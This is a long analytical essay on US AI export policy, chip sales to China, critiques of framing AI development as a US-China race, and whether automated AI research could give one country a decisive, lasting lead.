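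Those sums also have to cover projects outside AI, and the bank's chair has talked of using the whole $100 billion for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. DFC has never committed more than $12 billion in a year, while the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure plan to spend $660–690 billion in 2026. The institute wants the president or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of both agencies' limits, about $75 billion, for AI exports.

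Public money on this scale could matter in countries that companies would otherwise neglect, though it can't decide where the industry as a whole builds. A second paper, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), proposes concentrating on treaty allies and on undecided countries in the Global South, because companies left to themselves will go where the profits are. IFP suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and would avoid subsidising projects in Europe or the Gulf, where American companies are already well established.

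*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If that happens, a long list of signed contracts would be weak evidence that the programme had worked. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes better measures, such as how soon a data centre starts operating, how much of its capacity customers use, and whether they renew their contracts. It mentions a one-gigawatt project in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that has reportedly stalled.

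Diplomats are also in short supply. American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the United Arab Emirates before the May 2025 AI deal, and IFP doubts they could do the same in dozens of countries at once. By July 2026, officials were warning that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for the work.

### Three ways to supply a country

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order behind the programme, warned in November 2025 that the United States might help pay for data centres abroad and then discover that they were running Chinese or other foreign models (quoted in AI Frontiers). This could happen when a company sells chips outright, because it then has no say in which models they run.

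Ball's remedy is a managed package in which American model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, with some government support, would together build the infrastructure in the customer's country and run AI services on it. OpenAI already does something like this through "OpenAI for Countries", which offers local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs.

The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim prefer renting. The chips would stay in data centres in the United States or close allies, and foreign customers would use them over the internet. AI Frontiers favours a mixture of both ideas over outright sales. IFP also prefers renting for countries that aren't close allies, but would let American companies rent out chips from data centres they run in the customer's country.

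| | Selling chips outright | Managed package | Renting chips in American-run data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the chips | The buyer, once they arrive | Shared by contract; American companies usually operate them | The American operator, which can cut off a customer |
| Who chooses the models | The buyer | Mostly the American partners | The customer, within the operator's rules |
| Who earns what | The chip company, once per sale | Chip, cloud and model companies, over many years | The chip company once; the cloud company for as long as customers rent |
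| Main risk for Washington | Resale, smuggling, or use by Chinese developers | The buyer resents the terms | Customers want data and equipment at home |

Selling chips outright fits the market-share argument least well, even though the argument begins with chip sales. Sales bring in money quickly and may lead developers to learn CUDA, but they earn nothing further for American cloud or model companies. Renting out computing power brings in steady income and can start sooner, since the data centre may already exist. It also lets the operator check who its customers are and watch for suspiciously large training runs.

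The same features make renting unattractive to a government that wants control. Many countries restrict sending personal data abroad, and some want to own their chips on principle. Leicht thinks those that insist on ownership are partly mistaken, because chips wear out or become obsolete and their owners still depend on somebody else's models. But they may still refuse the American offer. Leicht notes that the Emirati deal included a promise not to switch to Chinese technology, and warns that allies might take offence at such a clause. One compromise would be to let buyers run open-weight models on the equipment, or take ownership of it after a few years, when it is no longer the newest.

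Qatar is getting two of the three models. Under an agreement of 23 November 2026, Washington will allow the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks, but no obligation to run American AI models. QAI's share is therefore close to an outright sale with security rules, and it does not resolve the problem Ball described.

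Washington's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also favours American operators. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new licence requirement for countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia if they meet reporting requirements, but local companies are not. That gives countries that want to own their chips a new reason to complain.

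### Whether China should be a customer too

Supporters of selling to countries such as Qatar and Indonesia disagree about selling to China. The Foundation for American Innovation wants to keep export controls on China because they prevent Chinese companies from filling foreign data centres with their own chips. In 2025 it also defended the Biden administration's three-tier diffusion rule, arguing that countries would align with the United States to move up a tier. The America First Policy Institute thought the rule needlessly alienated allies such as Portugal, but it too insists that American exports must not help Chinese companies or their AI.

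The White House has changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Krishnan spoke of "bipartisan and broad concern about what can happen to these GPUs" once they were inside China. Within months the administration lifted the restriction, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

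Only part of this case applies to selling Nvidia's chips to China. Chinese developers mostly use the chips to train and run Chinese models, so the sales would do little for American models. The United States could hope that these developers keep working in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, that Nvidia earns more to spend on research, and that Huawei loses customers.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the shipment of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to official records described in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That was roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. The approvals allowed Tencent to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that nobody has established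 how many chips arrived, and that Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

The approved total is larger than Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips, which AI Frontiers estimates at 805,000. Deliveries on that scale could take much business from Huawei, as Huang hoped. Whether this would hurt Huawei for long depends partly on Beijing, which can tell Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips and bear the cost of switching.

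## The case against treating AI development as a race

Officials who want to withhold chips from China and officials who want to sell American AI abroad both say they are trying to win a race. Critics object to what they call race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. They argue that AI competition doesn't fit the meaning of an arms race, that China isn't running the race Americans describe, that the framing serves companies that want money and lighter rules, and that countries gain power by using a technology widely rather than by inventing it first.

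### How the story spread

People began to speak of arms races in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals were competing to build battleships. The phrase came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear missiles, according to a short history by James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank.

People began calling AI development a race around 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By 2018 American journalists were writing about an "AI cold war". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications that used the phrase and traces it to a *Wired* article of October 2018. It argues that "AI race" can describe ordinary economic competition, whereas "arms race" and "cold war" present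 the other country as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of a race entered US policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Biden's advisers later feared that China would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close, and they define winning as having the world run on American technology. Washington still describes AI development as a race, even though it has changed the goal and partly reversed its policy on chip exports.

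In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of talking about AI: international competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. International competition was the most common of the four.

CSET's earlier study, *Mainframes*, looked at who used the competition frame to urge others to act. In the United States, these people came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments were the most prominent. Both studies measured what journalists printed, which may differ from what readers believed, and both predate ChatGPT.

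### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Political scientists usually reserve "arms race" for a reciprocal build-up in which two or more states acquire weapons unusually fast because each fears the other. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the term doesn't fit AI, because AI is not itself a weapon. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the arms-race narrative is a mistaken view of where AI's risks lie. A 2018 CNAS report, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a battleship.

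Lewis adds that a navy could count its rival's battleships, but there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead in AI. One can choose statistics on research spending, business adoption or military systems to support almost any answer. Private companies also build most AI, and they do so for profit. Lewis therefore considers revenue and market share the most reliable measures.

Military budgets give the objection some support. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of the whole defence request. Military AI has since become more urgent in Washington. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has ordered the armed forces to put AI into various systems and said that it "is going to be a race".

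A rivalry can also be real without meeting the textbook definition. The space race is widely regarded as real, even though it was a contest for prestige as well as military technology. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) shares Scharre and Roff's premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, but predicts that it will produce many arms races as governments and some armed groups develop algorithms for particular military uses. The Chinese army has a programme of "intelligentized warfare", and He and Heeks quote Chinese military experts who call such capabilities a focus of competition between major powers.

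Several critics of the metaphor accept that the competition is real, including Lewis and Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics. In an anthology summarised in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Harding calls competition between nations inevitable but argues that the arms-race label encourages nationalism and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) is less worried about the label and sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers.

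Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, offers a more useful set of terms than a simple yes or no. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, distinguishes four kinds of competition:

- A simple race has a finish line and one winner.
- An arms race depends on secrecy and on denying technology to the other side.
- An innovation race goes on through many rounds, and several countries can gain from it.
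- A platform race depends on how many people build on each side's products.

Graylin thinks the United States is putting its money into the simple race and the arms race while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. His description fits the export controls well but not the American AI Exports Program, which is an attempt to win a platform race.

The conceptual objection to calling AI development a race matters most when people propose Cold War remedies. A treaty can cap the number of missiles, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI, which nobody can count. The objection matters less for chip controls, because the case for them rests on what China could do with more compute, whatever one calls the competition.

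Lewis attacks the export controls directly, claiming that AI has no chokepoint because a country can combine weaker chips or compensate with better software. Chinese developers do both. But the claim is hard to reconcile with ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and a country that combines weaker chips has to make a great many of them.

### Whether China is running the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has been writing about race rhetoric since 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead.

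Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a stronger position, arguing in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, that a race to AGI exists, but among American companies. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They mainly want AI to raise productivity across the economy, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

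Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that so far only Washington seems to promote the idea of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They point out that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

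This evidence is mostly about what China has not announced or visibly done, and it would look much the same if China had a secret programme. But a large state project would require Beijing to concentrate computing power in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do that.

Calling the race a Western invention is also too simple. American alarm began with a Chinese government plan, and the most quoted line about the race came from Putin. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, including Alibaba, whose chief executive has called it the company's primary objective.

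Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, would give less weight to what either government says it wants. His theory of the "Thucydides trap" is that a rising power and an established one tend towards conflict because the rising power threatens to displace the other. On this view, AI will be at the centre of the rivalry whether or not Beijing cares about AGI. The theory is disputed, and He and Heeks cite scholars who think Allison chose his historical cases badly.

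A simpler reply is that two countries can compete with different goals. If China wants AI for its factories and its army, it needs many of the same chips, and American officials who fear the Chinese army have reason to withhold them. Amodei's case for export controls requires only that China would build very powerful systems if it had enough chips, not that it is trying to build them first.

The objection applies more strongly to arguments about speed. When American companies say they can't slow down because China won't, they assume that China is moving quickly toward the same goal. If Beijing isn't racing to AGI, the United States has more time than these companies suggest.

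That could change, partly because of what Americans say. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues both warn that talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start racing. If it did, knowing that the story had once been false would be little help. Ó hÉigeartaigh also finds it plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage from another paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

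### Who gains from the story

American technology companies have used the fear of China to seek government money and to argue against restrictions on their technology. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, while Facebook was under scrutiny over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

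In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor later vetoed the bill. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and also presents itself as a defence against Chinese superiority.

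AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), focuses more on regulation. It quotes politicians and lobbyists who said a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was necessary to beat China. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, chemicals and cars.

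The claim that America is in an AI race with China can be true even if it is useful to AI companies. Many people who make the claim have no commercial stake in it, and Transformer grants that some of the industry's advocates sincerely believe it. Commercial interest also can't fully explain the claim, because companies draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to keep chips from China, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. That both can invoke the race is a reason to distrust it as a guide to policy, since Congress can't tell from the goal of "beating China" which company is right.

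The critics also have ties to funders and to each other. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's chip controls. Transformer's article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his view of China.

The Cold War shows how a real rivalry can produce false alarms. American officials made policy based on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, though the Soviet Union did have nuclear weapons aimed at American cities. When lobbyists cite competition with China, it is therefore sensible to check each claim separately and ask how the proposed measure would affect China. A ban on chip sales would affect it fairly directly, and a change in copyright law much less directly.

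American voters seem to want both leadership and regulation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's race framing, more so among people who know AI tools well. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in June 2026 and found somewhat weaker support, with 43% saying it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI and 22% saying it was not too or not at all important. Respondents were three times as likely to name China as the more advanced country as to name the United States, although many were unsure. American models still get the highest test scores, so this result suggests that the fear of losing is more widespread than knowledge of who is ahead.

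Support for leading in AI weakens when pollsters present it as a trade-off with stricter rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey with similar results, but a group campaigning for artists' rights commissioned the poll.

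None of these polls can show whether talk of a race changes anyone's mind, because that requires giving different messages to randomly chosen groups. An early survey experiment that did so, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about a US–China arms race and concluded that anyone warning the public about the dangers of such a race also needs to explain the trade-offs between policies.

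### Whether using AI widely matters more than inventing it first

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts that countries compete through technology but thinks most people watch the wrong stage of the competition. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. A common theory holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits before others catch up. Ding proposes a slower process:

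1. Inventors make a breakthrough, but it does little for productivity at first, because businesses have organised their work around older methods.
2. Over several decades, businesses in many industries adapt the technology to their needs, add inventions of their own and train workers to use it.
3. The country with the widest supply of engineers who can do this work becomes more productive across its whole economy. Ding calls the schools, standards and professional links that produce them "skill infrastructure".
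4. Long years of faster growth pay for military and political power.

Ding's main evidence is historical and includes the American rise between about 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific of the new industries, and by 1914 its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States still became the leading economy, although it was behind Germany in much scientific research, so early control of a new industry did not decide the outcome.

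Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. British engineers had pioneered many of these tools. American armouries used them to make guns, and the methods then spread to sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and eventually cars. New technical institutes and the colleges that Congress began supporting with land grants in 1862 trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Engineers also standardised the sizes of screws and other parts, which made it easier to move methods between industries. The largest gains came decades after the first tools.

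Ding tells a similar story about Japan, which led the world in memory chips in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake their country, but the United States spread computing through more of its economy and stayed ahead.

Applied to AI, the theory means that having the best model matters less than how many hospitals, factories and offices can use a good one. Graylin gives the example of the American military, where certifying a model for classified work can take more than a year, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used one that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months in frontier models would be of little use to a military with delays that long.

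*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) draws on Ding to argue that China may be years ahead in deployment. It cites China's automated ports, its industrial robots and the use of DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. But many industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI, so counting them is a poor test of AI deployment. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than its research record would suggest, so his theory doesn't predict a Chinese victory.

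Ding's argument raises a problem for both American strategies, because selling chips to Qatar or withholding them from China does little to help an American hospital adopt AI. White House officials also speak of "diffusion", but they mean selling American AI abroad, whereas Ding means using AI throughout the domestic economy.

Supporters of export controls can answer that a chip shortage slows adoption too, because running a model for millions of people takes a lot of compute. Ding's historical evidence also covers only three industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages in 1900, including a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials.

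The more serious doubt is that AI may not spread like earlier technologies. Unlike machine tools, AI might do some of the work of training the engineers a factory lacks and designing its own successors. The country with the best models could then adopt and improve them faster. Arbel and Tokson concede that self-improving AI is a possible route to a durable lead, though they expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow it down. If they are wrong about those limits, the decades that Ding's process took would be a poor guide to how long a rival has to catch up.

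## Whether the contest has a finish line

In Ding's theory, the contest never quite ends, because countries keep adopting a general-purpose technology for decades. To win a race, a country would have to get so far ahead that its rival could no longer catch up. Building AGI first would not achieve that if China built it six months later and both countries kept competing. Neither would gaining a large share of the world market, because customers can change suppliers.

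The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes something closer to a real finish line, a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The American lead in AI capability is far smaller than that today. To become a decisive advantage, it would have to give Washington military or economic power that China could not resist, and do so before Chinese developers caught up.

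The case for export controls depends more on the contest having a finish line than the case for selling American AI does. Amodei hopes a temporary lead might become a lasting one, which would require something like a finish line, whereas Nvidia can profit from another year of sales even if the contest never ends. Without a finish line, the controls could still be worth having, but Washington would have to keep paying to renew its lead.

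Rendall and colleagues describe how superintelligence might give one nuclear power a decisive advantage over another. It might locate all the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or it might design an impenetrable missile defence. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, and others who expect spies to copy whatever gave the leader its edge. Even with a brilliant design for a missile shield, factories would need years to build the interceptors, and the other side could use that time to build more missiles.

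### How AI research could speed itself up

A lead of a few months looks far too short for any of this. It would matter much more if AI progress sped up enormously in that time, which could happen if AI took over AI research. Researchers at an AI company think of changes to a model, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. The more of this work their models can do, the sooner the company gets better models, which can then do more of it.

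Tom Davidson, who studies how automation might affect AI progress, divides this feedback loop into three steps. They appear in Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026):

1. Better AI does more research work, or does it better.
2. The extra work raises the total research effort, which also depends on how much compute is available for experiments.
3. More effort produces better AI.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much of each gain carries over into the next round. Suppose each advance leads to another half as large. The gains will shrink toward zero, and their total will approach twice the first advance. If each advance instead leads to a larger one, progress gets faster until something runs out.

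Compute is the most obvious limit on the loop, because a company can copy software in minutes but has to wait for new chips. Davidson therefore asks whether the loop would accelerate even if the supply of compute stayed fixed. Automated researchers may have many more good ideas than they have the chips to test. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, and a company could not discover those without more compute, however capable its AI became.

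Automating AI research could matter even if it doesn't set off an accelerating loop, usually called an "intelligence explosion". Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast whether or not such an explosion happens.

### The evidence on the loop in 2026

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, whose investigators spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises their findings. They estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

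Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Davidson nevertheless takes the doubling seriously. Anthropic's compute supply had not suddenly started growing faster, so if compute strictly limited progress, extra work by AI should have made little difference. Compute may or may not become the limit later.

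METR also publishes a more general measure, the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

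The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong contributor, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can take over three days of somebody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and that the human testers lack a regular employee's background knowledge. Real research is messier, and according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and fail at 75%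 of complex coding tasks for running models. So on OpenAI's own work, the agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a small fraction of 27 hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. Horizons estimated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam says the gap is growing. These figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR investigated Anthropic, which may be ahead of them. But if Anthropic's agents struggle with real work anywhere near as much, the loop has further to go than the headline horizon suggests.

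Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its index, on work its employees do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

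Forecasters disagree about how much this weakness matters, and it is one of their main disagreements. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks it matters less in AI research than elsewhere. Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours without any ability to ask profound new questions. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can find out by running an experiment. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that was most of a decade away.

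Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that the feedback loop will lead to runaway progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within three years, better software alone, on a fixed supply of compute, will produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such a speedup above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027.

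OpenAI's timetable falls between the two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The company expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments its staff run, because research has many other bottlenecks.

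Even a 10% chance of ten years' progress in six months would be a serious matter for any government, but it is a weak reason to assume that the race has a finish line. For there to be one, that progress would also have to give one country power over the other, which depends partly on how far behind the other country is.

### What a lag of several months is worth

Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023. With METR's doubling time, such a lag can be expressed as a ratio between the lengths of task each side's AI can do. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, a 7-month lag means the leader's AI can do tasks about 3.8 times as long as the follower's can (2^(7/3.6)).

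| Lag | Leader's horizon divided by follower's | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 14 months | 15 | Just under 2 hours |

The calculation assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. By the time the follower reaches the leader's present level, 7 months later, the leader has improved by the same factor, so neither the lag nor the ratio changes. With faster progress, the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage. If the loop halved both sides' doubling time to 1.8 months, a 7-month lag would make the leader's horizon 15 times as long as the follower's, instead of 3.8 times.

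A decisive advantage probably requires the leader to pull away. If the leader keeps doubling every 3.6 months while a follower with less compute and weaker AI researchers doubles every 7.2, then after a year a 7-month lag grows to 13 months and the ratio between them rises from 3.8 to about 12. The feedback loop matters to the race mainly because it could widen the gap in this way, since a loop that ran at the same speed in both countries would transform the world without deciding which came out ahead.

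Copying can help a trailing developer catch up. Chan describes campaigns in which Chinese developers collected answers from American models to train their own, though this can improve a model only so much. A leader that feared copying could keep its strongest AI for internal research, but it would lose the revenue from selling it and would still have to protect the model and its methods from spies.

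None of these ratios measures power. The same multiple doesn't even represent the same gain in ability at different points on METR's scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

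The larger difficulty is that military power depends on whether an AI can do particular things, such as finding a hidden submarine. If neither side's AI can do that, a ratio of 15 won't help the leader. If the leader's AI can barely do it and the follower's falls just short, a ratio of 1.8 might be enough. The leader also needs sensors and weapons to act on what its AI finds, and enough compute to run many copies of it. A defender may need less capable AI than an attacker, or no AI at all if it can protect its missiles in a simpler way.

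### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is a good test of whether reaching a powerful weapon first gives a country lasting control. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That four-year lead was much longer than the present American lead in AI, and the Soviet Union had no bomb during it, whereas China has models somewhat weaker than the American ones.

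The monopoly gave Washington little control over Moscow. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted until May 1949.

The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in mid-1947, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, which had a huge army in the middle of Europe. Some Americans suggested a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman didn't want to start one. An advantage in weapons is much less useful when a rival knows they won't be used.

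The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The estimate was wrong partly because American officials didn't know how much the Soviets had stolen. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed American designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet device closely copied the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The same could happen with AI, because its most valuable secrets fit on a few hard drives.

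The nuclear comparison doesn't account for AI's feedback loop, which might let a lead grow by itself. Atomic bombs don't help physicists invent better ones, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device within a year of the United States' 1952 hydrogen bomb test. A government might also be more willing to use AI, for example to disable a rival's networks, than to destroy cities with nuclear weapons. The nuclear case is good evidence that an ordinary lead doesn't last and may not bring control even while it does, but it has little bearing on a lead that widens every month.

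### What China is trying to do

Chinese policy documents set targets for how widely people use AI but no date for building AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative. They call for new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

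China's planning agency puts the penetration rate of AI in key industries above 80%, according to *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a 1 December report by the state news agency Xinhua. This doesn't show that China has met its 2027 target early, because the target covers devices and agents, not industries. A penetration rate can also be high when most firms use AI for very little. The report is more informative about priorities. The planning agency plans to concentrate on uses such as mining, work at heights and disaster response, and more than 30 national bases help companies try out AI in practice.

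Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond these plans. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of achieving AGI, but Chan thinks the Chinese industry is running "several different AI races", in efficient models, adoption and robots. Chan thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest were only about compute and AGI. Money is part of the reason, since Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, less than a tenth of what the largest American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

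Several things might have changed Beijing's mind in 2026. One is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which Mowshowitz observes even people who doubted a general acceleration could regard as a sudden jump. When METR added an early version to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A jump of that size would worry any rival government, but that government might respond by strengthening its cyber defences or regulations, which would not amount to racing for AGI.

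Chinese plans from later in the year still concentrate on applications. In September the industry ministry published a plan to use AI to make Chinese software companies more competitive, with goals for 2028 that include better coding tools and development platforms (People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026)). But American companies also use coding agents to speed up AI research, so success would give Chinese developers some of what they need for a feedback loop of their own.

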